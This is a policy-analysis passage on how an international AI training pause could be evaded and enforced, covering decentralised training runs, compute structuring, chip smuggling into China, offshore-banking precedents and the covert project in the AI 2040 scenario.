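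Heim and Pilz consider fears about decentralised training overstated, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centres for a frontier run, and governments could track their chip purchases. Laying fibre between hidden sites would also require conspicuous construction. The fibre argument is convincing for sites that need dedicated fibre, but less so for sites that can use an ordinary internet connection.

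### The largest public runs

Several companies and volunteer networks have trained models over the internet and published the results. The table lists three of these runs. The last compute figure is an estimate from a standard formula, six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of words).

| Run | Year | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
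| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP |

Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B run without approval. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the result as broadly competitive with similarly sized models trained on central clusters. According to Rahman, the participants' chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time rather than waiting for data, and the model matched Llama-2-70B, Meta's 2023 model, after training on substantially fewer tokens. The run used just under half the compute at which the draft treaty would ban training, and 48 times the amount at which monitoring would begin.

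These results are evidence against the earlier view of Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, who told Transformer that the internet was too slow and unreliable for frontier training runs and that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible. Epoch AI's later review concluded that internet training was probably feasible even at frontier scale. The question is still open because the largest public run is about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs such as the one for xAI's Grok 4.

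Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in decentralised training runs was growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. At those rates, decentralised runs would catch up around 2031. Epoch AI doubted that the growth would last until then, because the networks would have to attract an enormous number of chips.

At 20-fold growth, the largest decentralised run should have increased about tenfold between December 2025 and October 2026, from Epoch AI's figure of up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP to about 6 × 10^24. Neither of the 2026 runs in the table comes near that. Either growth has slowed or a larger run has yet to appear, and both possibilities support Epoch AI's doubts.

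Epoch AI looked at volunteer computing to judge how far the networks could grow. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on people's home computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A network running at that speed could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the compute behind GPT-4. Kryś and colleagues caution that simulating proteins and training AI are very different tasks, so the speed of one does not carry over directly to the other.

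This forecast is a poor guide to what a government could do. Volunteer networks and start-ups have to persuade other people to lend their chips, whereas a government could use its own hidden stock. The frontier would also be easier to catch up with if an agreement were slowing its progress. The public runs are still useful evidence because they show that the method works at 10^23 FLOP, and a government could copy the published techniques.

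### What dispersion costs

In Rahman's simulation, the hardware for a dispersed run of 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much as the hardware for the same run at a central site. A dispersed run of 10^26 FLOP needs hardware that costs more than 100 times as much as the dispersed 10^25 run, and the model is only about as good as one a central site could train with a fifth of the compute.

Rahman extrapolated these figures from small experiments, with models of up to 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies training at once. The largest simulated runs have up to 250 times as many copies. He considers the finding that dispersed runs could exceed the proposed limits robust, but the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain. Under more cautious assumptions about one form of compression, a run on 2,000 sites would be equivalent to about half as much central-site compute as he estimates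 in his best guess.

Rahman's model could be wrong in either direction. Covenant-72B compressed its data about nine times more than he had first assumed was practical, with negligible loss of quality, and he changed the model to match. Other assumptions may make evasion look easier than it is. He assumes that every site finishes its share of the work on time, and that the evader has enough good text to train at 10^26 FLOP without repeating any, which is more than anyone has so far collected from the open web.

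*Agora* (2026), by the company Pluralis Research, reports that 330 contributors trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days, mostly on gaming cards, while people joined and left throughout. The network processed 63 percent as much text per unit of computing power as a central cluster of H100s would have, so the same work took about 1.6 times as much computing power. This penalty is smaller than Rahman's estimate, but the run was nearly 400 times smaller than 10^25 FLOP and the penalty grows with the number of copies, so the two figures are compatible.

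A threefold cost is a strong reason for a private company to build one large site instead. Rahman notes that nobody would currently pay it. A government might pay it if it valued the result enough, for the same reason that Iraq accepted the inefficiency of calutrons.

### Work that needs no large cluster

A large cluster helps most with pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Rahman describes pretraining as the stage that needs the most compute and communication. Much of the later work needs less of both, and some needs hardly any communication between sites.

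Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually to give it a particular skill. Sixteen H100s, which owners need not register, could reach the draft treaty's fine-tuning limit of 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks at full speed. Reaching its pretraining limit would take them two years. Anyone can download a capable model to start from, so a rule on cluster size protects less against illegal fine-tuning than against illegal pretraining.

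Reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily after pretraining, suits dispersed sites especially well. The model produces many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Producing attempts takes most of the computation, and sites can do it independently. Each site needs only a copy of the model, which can be a few updates out of date.

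Prime Intellect tested dispersed training with INTELLECT-2, a model of 32 billion parameters that it trained further on more than 800 machines. The network used four times as much compute to produce attempts as to update the model. Kryś and colleagues report that the result seemed to perform worse than the model it started from, though dispersion may not have been the cause. The run therefore shows that the method is practical, but not that it improves a model.

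Running a trained model takes less hardware than training it. DeepSeek V3 fills about 671 gigabytes if each parameter takes up one byte, and 16 H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory. An unregistered cluster could therefore run a model of that size for a small number of users. Kryś and colleagues note that serving large numbers of people still requires specialised chips in large data centres, so governments keep some control over how widely such a model is used.

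Research into better training methods may need the least hardware. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the hardware needed to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow such progress dramatically.

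The count gives minor and major innovations equal weight and covers only those that two developers chose to use. Barnett also found that, among innovations that took significant resources, the amount required doubled each year, so a fixed limit might block more of them in future. Still, a limit that allowed half of the past innovations would do little for the draft treaty's aim of stopping algorithmic progress.

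A limit on cluster size is a reasonable way to control large pretraining runs, but it is poorly suited to fine-tuning and research. A limit low enough to catch those would also cover ordinary university laboratories. An agreement meant to control fine-tuning and research needs rules that apply to the work itself, which will be much harder for inspectors to check.

### Splitting a run to stay below a limit

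Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for splitting one training run into smaller jobs so that each stays below a reporting threshold. Rahman compares it to a bank customer splitting a large cash sum into deposits too small for the bank to have to report. In both cases the customer is breaking the rule, but an organisation that sees only one piece has no reason to notice.

If a developer divides a run of 10^25 FLOP equally among ten cloud companies, each company sees a job of 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold, although the model as a whole reaches it. A rule that counts the total is easy to write but harder to enforce, because someone has to discover that the ten jobs belong together.

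Banks deal with the problem by sharing information with the authorities, who can add up the deposits. Heim and Pilz recommend something similar for cloud companies, which already know who rents large amounts of compute and how their customers use it. Kryś and colleagues agree that detection depends on such sharing, but judged in 2025 that work on identifying cloud customers and monitoring their jobs was progressing too slowly. Sharing would not reveal chips that an evader owns and has not declared, since no company would be monitoring them.

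The draft treaty already prohibits dispersed training. It counts linked sites as one cluster if their connection reaches 25 gigabits per second, and it counts sites that work together as one cluster even over slower connections. The second rule matters because almost no internet connection outside a data centre reaches 25 gigabits per second. A home connection uploads at about a four-hundredth of that speed, and Covenant-72B's participants trained over ordinary internet links.

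*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concedes that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". An inspector who found one small site would see a legal number of chips, and the owner could deny any connection with other sites. Researchers at MIRI, an American organisation, also wrote the draft, and Rahman works there too. The proposal, the criticism and the fix therefore all come from MIRI, and nobody outside it appears to have tested the fix.

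### Why a dispersed project might not stay secret

MIRI argues that dispersion makes each site harder to notice but the whole project harder to hide. A dispersed run needs more chips, buildings, and people to install and repair the equipment than a central one. Rahman assesses how well several measures that exploit this would work against private evaders and against governments.

| Measure | Against private evaders | Against governments | Experience so far |
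|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | No global register; location checks are only a proposal |
| Whistleblower programme | High | Low | In use in American financial regulation |
| Limit on a cluster's memory | Medium | Medium | Simulation only |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Similar visits in nuclear arms control |

He rejects two others. Limits on internet speed would burden everyone, and he rates monitoring of internet traffic as almost useless.

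A chip register works against dispersed training because dispersion lowers efficiency, and an evader has to make up for the loss with extra chips from a stock that inspectors are counting. Location checks would make the register harder to cheat. A trusted server would send a chip an encrypted question and time the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. If many chips stopped answering at once, that would also be a warning. Current chips cannot do this, so the checks would not cover the existing stock.

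Rahman's memory limit also works indirectly, by raising the number of sites an evader needs. MIRI's post estimated that the limit would nearly double the evader's cost, while Rahman's later paper estimated a 50 percent increase. Both figures come from his simulator. The number of extra people who would have to know about the project is more important than either figure.

How much those people matter depends on how likely each is to talk. If everyone who knows about a project independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one person will do so is 39 percent with 50 people and over 99 percent with 500. If each person's chance is only 0.1 percent, the chance with 500 people is 39 percent. A government can select loyal staff and threaten the rest, so 0.1 percent may be the more realistic figure for a state project. This is probably why Rahman rates whistleblowers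 high against private evaders and low against governments.

The American securities regulator pays people who report fraud between 10 and 30 percent of the resulting penalty, and its programme has recovered billions of dollars. The US Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal exports of AI chips. These programmes are useful to people who can safely contact the American authorities, but would be much less useful to a technician inside another government's secret project.

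Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip to remain useful even if developers spread their work over fairly small clusters, because neither depends on seeing a building from above.

MIRI's argument is weakest for small runs. Its post assumes tens of thousands of sites, and Rahman's paper refers to hundreds or thousands. But Rahman also calculates that the hardware for a dispersed run just above the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would cost less than $2 million. A project of that size would involve few sites and people, so it would get most of the benefit of dispersion without the exposure. A dispersed evader could therefore break the strictest limit with the least risk of detection.

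Suppose inspectors have a 90 percent chance of finding one large site and a 1 percent chance of finding each small one. If an evader divides the work among 100 small sites, inspectors have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. Dispersion lowers the risk of discovery in this example, but by less than the difference between 90 and 1 percent suggests. Using fewer small sites would not remove the risk either, because the work would take longer and each site would have to stay hidden for longer.

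Rahman expects that records and equipment found at one site could expose the rest, but newer training methods let a run continue when some sites drop out. He therefore recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites at once. As a precedent, he cites the inspections, up to 18 a year, that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities from 2011. Those inspectors were checking weapons at facilities they already knew about, which is much easier than establishing that a room with 16 legal chips belongs to an illegal network.

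According to MIRI's post, an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. Rahman is more cautious in his paper. He accepts that no single measure would defeat a determined government, but thinks the combination would restore inspectors' ability to find covert projects. Governments have used some of these measures elsewhere, but nobody has tried the combination, even in an exercise against a team playing the evader. Such an exercise would be fairly cheap, because a government could set up a few small sites of its own and ask inspectors to find them.

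The measures would also affect people who have nothing to hide. Kryś and colleagues report that start-ups working on decentralised training had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. They say the technology could let hospitals or companies train a shared model without handing over private data, and could reduce the dominance of a few large developers. They also warn that a network with no central operator might have no off-switch. An agreement restricting large training runs would have to specify whether such networks could continue under licence, and who would be responsible for any violations.

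## Countries and cloud services outside the monitoring

Inspectors can search for a network of small sites only where a government lets them in. An evader who moves the work to another country may not have to hide it. The host government may have refused to join the agreement, may have joined without enforcing it, or may lack the staff for inspections.

Work can move abroad if someone ships chips to the host country, or if a developer stays at home and rents chips already there. Renting requires very little data transfer. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that the largest freely available models are about one terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to download at one gigabit per second. He also warns that researchers could move to countries that do not let inspectors interview them.

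Economists have measured this kind of displacement in offshore banking, where tax evaders could choose between countries that shared information and countries that did not. Nobody has measured it for a treaty on AI, because no such treaty exists.

### Offshore deposits after the treaties of 2009

French banks report their customers' investment income to the French tax authorities, but for a long time Swiss banks did not. In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information. Within five days all the havens had promised to comply, and by the end of the year they had signed more than 300 treaties.

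The treaties raised the risk of detection only slightly, because a tax authority could request information only about a particular taxpayer and had to have a well-documented suspicion already. The United States made 894 requests between 2006 and 2010, although one Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, studied how depositors responded. The Bank for International Settlements gave them confidential figures on deposits in 13 havens, broken down by the depositors' home country, for every quarter from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. For each pair of countries, such as France and Switzerland, they estimated

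log(deposits) = pair constant + quarter constant + β × treaty + error

"Treaty" is 1 once the pair has a treaty and 0 before. The pair constant controls for fixed features such as distance and a common language, and the quarter constant controls for events that affected every haven, such as the financial crisis. So β measures how deposits changed after a pair got a treaty, relative to the change in pairs that had none.

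A treaty reduced deposits by an estimated 11 percent, and the result's statistical significance implies a plausible range of roughly 1 to 20 percent. About half the money probably belonged to companies and others with no tax to evade, so tax evaders' own deposits may have fallen by about 22 percent, with most of their money staying where it was.

Depositors who moved their money mostly chose another haven. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Deposits grew by 60 percent in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15 percent in Guernsey, which signed 19. Each additional treaty France signed raised French deposits by about 1.2 percent in havens without a French treaty, but not in havens with one.

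As a rough calculation of the net effect, suppose French residents hold 100 units of deposits in havens, 10 of them in a haven that signs a treaty with France. One version of the regression implies that about 1.4 of those 10 units leave, while deposits in the other havens grow by about 1.1 units in total. Displacement would then offset about four-fifths of the fall in the treaty haven, although both estimates have wide margins of error.

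Johannesen and Zucman also checked whether havens that signed treaties were declining for other reasons. Treaties made no detectable difference to deposits between banks, which they should not affect. When Johannesen and Zucman allowed for separate yearly changes in every home country and every haven, they still found a modest fall in deposits after treaties, but could no longer detect the shift to other havens. The evidence that treaties reduced deposits is therefore stronger than the evidence that the money moved to other havens.

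After France and Switzerland amended their treaty in 2009, the wealth manager of one of France's richest people was recorded suggesting that the client's $160 million in undeclared Swiss accounts be moved to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, because none of them had agreed to share information with France. The money went back to France only after the press published the recordings.

Richer evaders may also have moved their money more readily. Almost a quarter of haven deposits officially belonged to other havens, largely because evaders held accounts through shell companies. Johannesen and Zucman's estimates imply that if a haven signed a treaty with a country whose residents held 10 percent of the haven's ordinary foreign deposits, these shell-company deposits would fall by about 6 percent. If those residents also owned about 10 percent of the shell-company deposits, more than half of their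 share must have left the haven.

### Automatic exchange among many countries

In 2014 governments agreed on the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). Banks in participating countries identify accounts that belong to foreign residents and report them every year, without waiting for a request. The tax authorities then pass the information to the account holders' home countries. By 2025, 125 tax administrations were taking part, including those of the main havens. The United States was not among them, and runs its own system, which requires foreign banks to report on American customers.

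Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, compared deposits in havens with deposits in other countries from late 2014 to late 2017. Deposits in havens fell by 11.5 percent, or about $45 billion, after the new reporting rules, while foreign deposits in the United States rose by about $55 billion. The American increase was larger than the fall in the havens, so some of the money must have come from elsewhere. Their data don't show how much evaders moved back to their home countries.

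In *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange*, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2024) matched 300,000 reports on foreign accounts with the tax records and bank transfers of about 5 million adults in Denmark. People began transferring more money home from their own haven accounts in 2013, when governments were preparing the standard for automatic exchange, and the number declaring foreign financial income roughly tripled once exchange began. The tax authorities also audited 500 people, chosen at random from those whose foreign banks had reported considerably more income than they had declared. Combining the effects of transfers, declarations and audits, Boas and colleagues estimate that automatic exchange closed about two-thirds of Denmark's offshore tax gap, mostly because people brought money home.

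This is a much better result than the treaties of 2009 achieved, probably because coverage was wider and reporting was automatic. Boas and colleagues caution that other countries may not match it. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026), a review for the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre, cites a study in which the standard increased the return of money by up to 73 percent where havens enforced it strongly. Where havens enforced it weakly, depositors did not respond at all. A country that joins but does not properly enforce the standard can therefore be as useful to evaders as one that stays out.

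Some evaders switched to assets that the standard did not cover. Parrinello reports that about 9 percent of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, some $45 billion, went into British property.

Parrinello also notes that the amount of wealth offshore has not fallen, though tax authorities can now see much more of it. An AI agreement could likewise leave chips in other countries as long as inspectors knew what the chips were doing. Inspectors would also have an advantage over tax authorities, because a haven can accept any amount of money, while a country can host only as much training as its chips can perform.

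### Estimates of chips smuggled into China

American controls on exports of advanced chips to China provide the closest evidence about AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a Washington think tank, expected smuggling to grow because chips sold outside China would keep improving while the limit for China stayed fixed, and because more chips in the world would mean more chances to divert some.

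Later estimates suggest that it did grow. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that work to 2025. The most detailed estimate is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Because every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, *Diversion and resale* estimates the total separately at each of those two points.

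For the supply-side estimate, they added up alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to account for claims that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then increased it to account for undiscovered cases. Their central assumption was that journalists and prosecutors had found a quarter of the smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on the detection rate for tax evasion.

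At the Chinese end, they multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold in a year. For 2024 they assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. They then added an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers.

| Estimate | What it counts | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
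| Zakaria | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, supply end | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, Chinese end | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined figure equals about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. Its range is narrower than either method's because Epoch AI averaged random draws from both. This narrowing is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated, but both methods use several of the same cases, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Zakaria's estimate isn't independent either, since he started from the CNAS figure.

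The evidence for individual cases is also uneven. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of Epoch AI's list. In one, American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. The indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as reaching China, although other passages suggest a larger share. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and says it complies with export law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

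Much less has been proved in court. Epoch AI cites a plea agreement covering 1,776 H100s, and in May, Fortune (2026) described a growing list of prosecutions. Nvidia maintains that the diversion that authorities and journalists have found is insignificant beside the capacity China already has. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that view, but the total proved in court is indeed small.

A 2025 rule change offers a limited test of displacement. In April the United States began requiring licences for the H20, which Nvidia had been selling to China in large numbers. Over the next three months smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites. Some buyers probably turned to smugglers because they could no longer buy the H20. But the chip most in demand on the black market was the much faster B200, which the controls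 had already banned, so some of this trade would have happened anyway.

### Renting computing power abroad

Epoch AI's estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The controls generally allowed these rentals if the customer was not on a sanctions list, so most were legal and do not count as evasion. They still show how easily work can move when a rule covers the sale of chips but not their use.

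The amount of compute China obtains through unmonitored countries and cloud services is very uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents and lists remote access and smuggling as the two main unknowns. King (2026) argues in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's AI compute by more than 60 percent, though this figure describes what is possible and is not a measurement.

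Renting could plausibly match smuggling in scale because five American companies own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute. If smugglers have taken 3 percent of the world total to China, Chinese companies could obtain as much without moving any chips by renting about 4 percent of what those five own.

The United States has begun to restrict Chinese companies' use of rented data centres abroad. Its November 2026 rule on remote access limits shipments to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where these companies have trained models in such centres, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over these rentals.

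Renting chips from a cloud company is riskier for an evader than owning smuggled ones, because the company has records and can end the contract. But a customer who downloaded the finished model before being cut off can still run it on a few chips at home.

### The country-tier rule of January 2025

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to close the routes through other countries all at once. Its AI Diffusion Framework divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could import advanced chips freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes faced an effective ban, and all other countries faced caps on the number of chips and detailed security conditions. Large American cloud companies would also have had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

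CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that one aim of the rule was to stop chips from reaching China, which they increasingly did through third countries. The rule would have tightened controls on the likely detours before most smugglers used them. The AI company Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, urged the government not to delay the rule, arguing that smugglers would use the time to move chips through third countries.

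The burden would have fallen mostly on countries that had done nothing wrong. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* points out that the rule put EU members in different tiers, which split the single market. It adds that some of the caps made little commercial sense and could soon have become obsolete.

The government never enforced the rule before rescinding it in November 2026, so nobody knows how much smuggling it would have prevented. The remote-access rule that replaced it burdens ordinary buyers less, but officials will have a harder time finding out who is renting chips than counting chips at a port.

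### Why an agreement would work differently

Export controls deny goods to a country that has not agreed to go without them. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise and journalists can interview them. American inspectors have no right to visit Chinese data centres. If China joined an agreement, its police and customs officers could pursue the same dealers, and foreign inspectors could count the chips in its large data centres. Smuggling by private companies would then probably be much harder.

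The opposite would hold if the Chinese or American government were itself the evader. A government could order its customs officers to let shipments through and put the chips in military sites, which Barnett expects governments to be reluctant to open. Barnett also warns that a government could stockpile chips before a ban begins.

American chip controls are aimed mainly at China, so smugglers have looked for the best route into one country. Under a global agreement, an evader could choose any country outside the monitoring and might not need to bring the chips home. A host would face more danger than a tax haven does, because other governments might treat a secret AI project on its territory as a threat to their own security and could respond with much more than financial sanctions.

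Past smuggling rates are therefore a poor forecast of how many chips would escape an agreement, but they do show what the agreement would have to deal with on its first day. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may have no formal records and so be invisible to investigators who start from sales and financial documents.

### Counting chips and checking customers

The Megaspeed case shows that even simple chip accounting can help. Anyone who had regularly compared the company's imports with the number of chips at its sites would have had reason to ask questions long before the criminal investigation.

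Cloud companies could make a similar check on people by establishing who is really renting from them, as banks must do for accounts. The banks' record suggests that this would fail more often when people rent through companies. Parrinello reports that tax authorities could match between 82 and 96 percent of accounts held directly by individuals to a taxpayer. In Denmark and Britain, they could match only 60 percent of passive companies, which just hold money or investments, to their real owners.

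It also matters who does the checking. Leaked data from one Isle of Man bank show that it did not have to report 81 percent of the wealth of its customers from participating countries, because the duty had passed to smaller firms, such as funds and trust companies, some of which the customers controlled. Cloud computing has resellers, and an agreement that let them vouch for their own customers would risk the same problem. Parrinello recommends making banks responsible for every account they hold. The equivalent for AI would be to make the owner of the data centre responsible, even when a reseller sells the time on its chips.

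### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require chip-makers to verify the location of advanced AI chips and report suspected diversion. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said chip tracking was feasible. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account.

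As drafted, the bill would accept inspections, sworn statements from companies, or signals from the chips. Sworn statements are the weakest, because a company that has diverted its chips can also lie about them. Signals are the hardest to evade. Infobae reports that in September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that they were also the cheapest.

How precise a location signal must be depends on where the chip is supposed to be. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres, because signals cannot travel faster than light, so it cannot be in China. A chip in northern Vietnam is harder to distinguish from one just across the Chinese border, so a verifier would need a server nearby and a much faster reply.

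Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that monitors chips in different data centres and can show which country they are in. It introduced the tool in December 2025. Around the end of November 2026 it said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology, The Standard reports. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century. The attached measures did not include the Remote Access Security Act.

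Even a reliable location check would only reveal diversion, and could not switch the chips off. It would also do nothing about rental, since a chip in a Malaysian data centre would pass the check whoever was using it. Foster plans to propose a stricter system next year, in which each advanced chip would have to verify a licence before going online.

### Cutting off countries that stay out

The draft treaty would pressure non-members mainly by cutting off their chip supply. Barnett thinks diplomatic and economic pressure, or the threat of force, could be enough to manage a small number of uncooperative countries. He thinks it might become impossible to account for the world's stock of chips if such countries already held many untracked ones.

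A cut-off takes effect slowly, and advance warning weakens it. Rhodium Group reports that newspapers described planned American limits on high-bandwidth memory six months before they took effect in December 2024, which gave Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, time to stockpile it. Suppliers also have to act together for a cut-off to work. When American toolmakers had to withdraw their engineers from advanced Chinese chip plants in 2022, Dutch and Japanese competitors had to remove only those with American passports. Another bill attached to the defence package, the Match Act, would press these allies to restrict both sales and maintenance.

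Evidence from offshore banking suggests that staying out of an agreement can also become more profitable as other countries join. Johannesen and Zucman argue that deposits moved to havens with fewer treaties, which gave havens a reason to sign as few as they could. The two researchers therefore favour a single agreement that covers many countries at once. A country that stayed out of an AI agreement might also attract investment from developers who could not train models elsewhere, although cutting off its chip supply would limit it to chips it already had or could smuggle in.

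The G20 judged tax havens by the number of treaties they signed, and almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens. Those treaties did nothing to stop tax evasion. A chip-monitoring agreement that rewarded countries simply for joining could have similar results. It would be better to judge members by the share of their chips that inspectors can account for.

### Objections from governments

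Governments could reasonably object to chips that a foreign authority can monitor or disable. A location check reveals at least roughly where a country keeps its computing power, possibly including military sites. Under a licence system like Foster's, whoever issued the licences could even disable computers in other countries. If an American agency held that power, other governments might prefer slower chips that it did not control, and China would have another reason to build its own. An international body might be more acceptable, but it would have to keep the data secret from its own members.

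Poorer countries object to a different rule, under which a country must collect and send its own bank data through the CRS before it can receive any. Many developing countries lack the staff and secure systems to do this, and some governments have also chosen not to share information with them. An AI agreement that demanded the same inspections everywhere could leave countries that were willing to join outside the monitoring. Parrinello proposes relaxing the CRS requirement for developing countries, and an AI agreement could also pay for their inspections.

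The hardest case is a government that never agreed to the rules. Members have the right to refuse to sell it chips, even if it considers the refusal unfair. Threatening force over a data centre on its own territory is much harder to justify, especially if the members keep large AI systems of their own. The United States stayed out of the CRS, attracted deposits and remained the world's largest financial centre, so smaller countries have some reason to expect that powerful ones will not follow the rules they set for others.

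## What a displaced AI project could still achieve

A government that hid chips before an agreement began would have far less compute than developers working under inspection. People who study covert projects disagree about how much this would hold the government back. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, is the most detailed public attempt to work this out.

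### The covert project in *AI 2040*

The scenario, called Plan A, is its authors' recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence, only delay it until the world is ready.

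Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the steps. The two governments take joint control of new chips at the factories, trace existing ones through sales records, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The scenario's authors think the governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Alexander supposes that China hides the other 1.5 percent and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can.

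The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement and did it competently. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project.

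The branch of the scenario that follows a Chinese covert project assumes a smaller stock of chips. One author told a reader that it was about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of a world total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. Roughly half of the world total would be doing AI research and development. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips already smuggled into China is 660,000 H100-equivalents. A government would have to collect those from their present owners, and by 2029 they would be at least three years old. The authors call their analysis a best guess and say that team members had different intuitions about it.

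They expect the covert project to be slow mainly because it has so little compute. Developers improve AI by training larger models, which takes chips, and by finding better methods, which usually takes chips for experiments. Plan A steers companies towards gains that come from adding chips. Better methods are information, so they would spread to a covert project, especially since the plan requires frontier research centres to publish how they train their models. Chips would not spread this way once inspectors controlled the factories, so the project would fall further behind the monitored developers in hardware.

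Alexander reports that, by the authors' calculation, the hidden project would need more than a decade to give China a decisive strategic advantage. The agreement's members therefore have to learn how to make advanced AI safe before a covert project could overtake them. The authors also expect that by 2040 better technology, including lie detectors, would let each government be very confident that the other had no such project.

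In the scenario, the pause takes full effect in early 2030, and without it developers would reach superintelligence in 2031. The covert project does not get there until about 2044, even though it can read nearly all the published research. One baffled reader asked why a year's work should take the project more than ten, and an author replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the project has very little.

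A rough calculation, separate from the authors' model, shows how much this answer depends on diminishing returns. The hidden stock is 1/200 of the research compute. If progress were proportional to compute, the covert project would need 200 years to match one year of work with the full research compute. If progress rose with the square root of compute, so that four times as many chips doubled the pace, it would need about 14 years, which is close to the scenario's dates. With a cube root, it would need just under six. Nobody has measured which of these relationships is most accurate for research on this scale.

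### A small share of a very large total

The same stock looks much larger beside the limits in proposed agreements. The figures in this and the following calculations are not the AI Futures Project's. If the chips average 30 percent of their peak speed over the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year, the project can perform

500,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 5 × 10^27 FLOP a year

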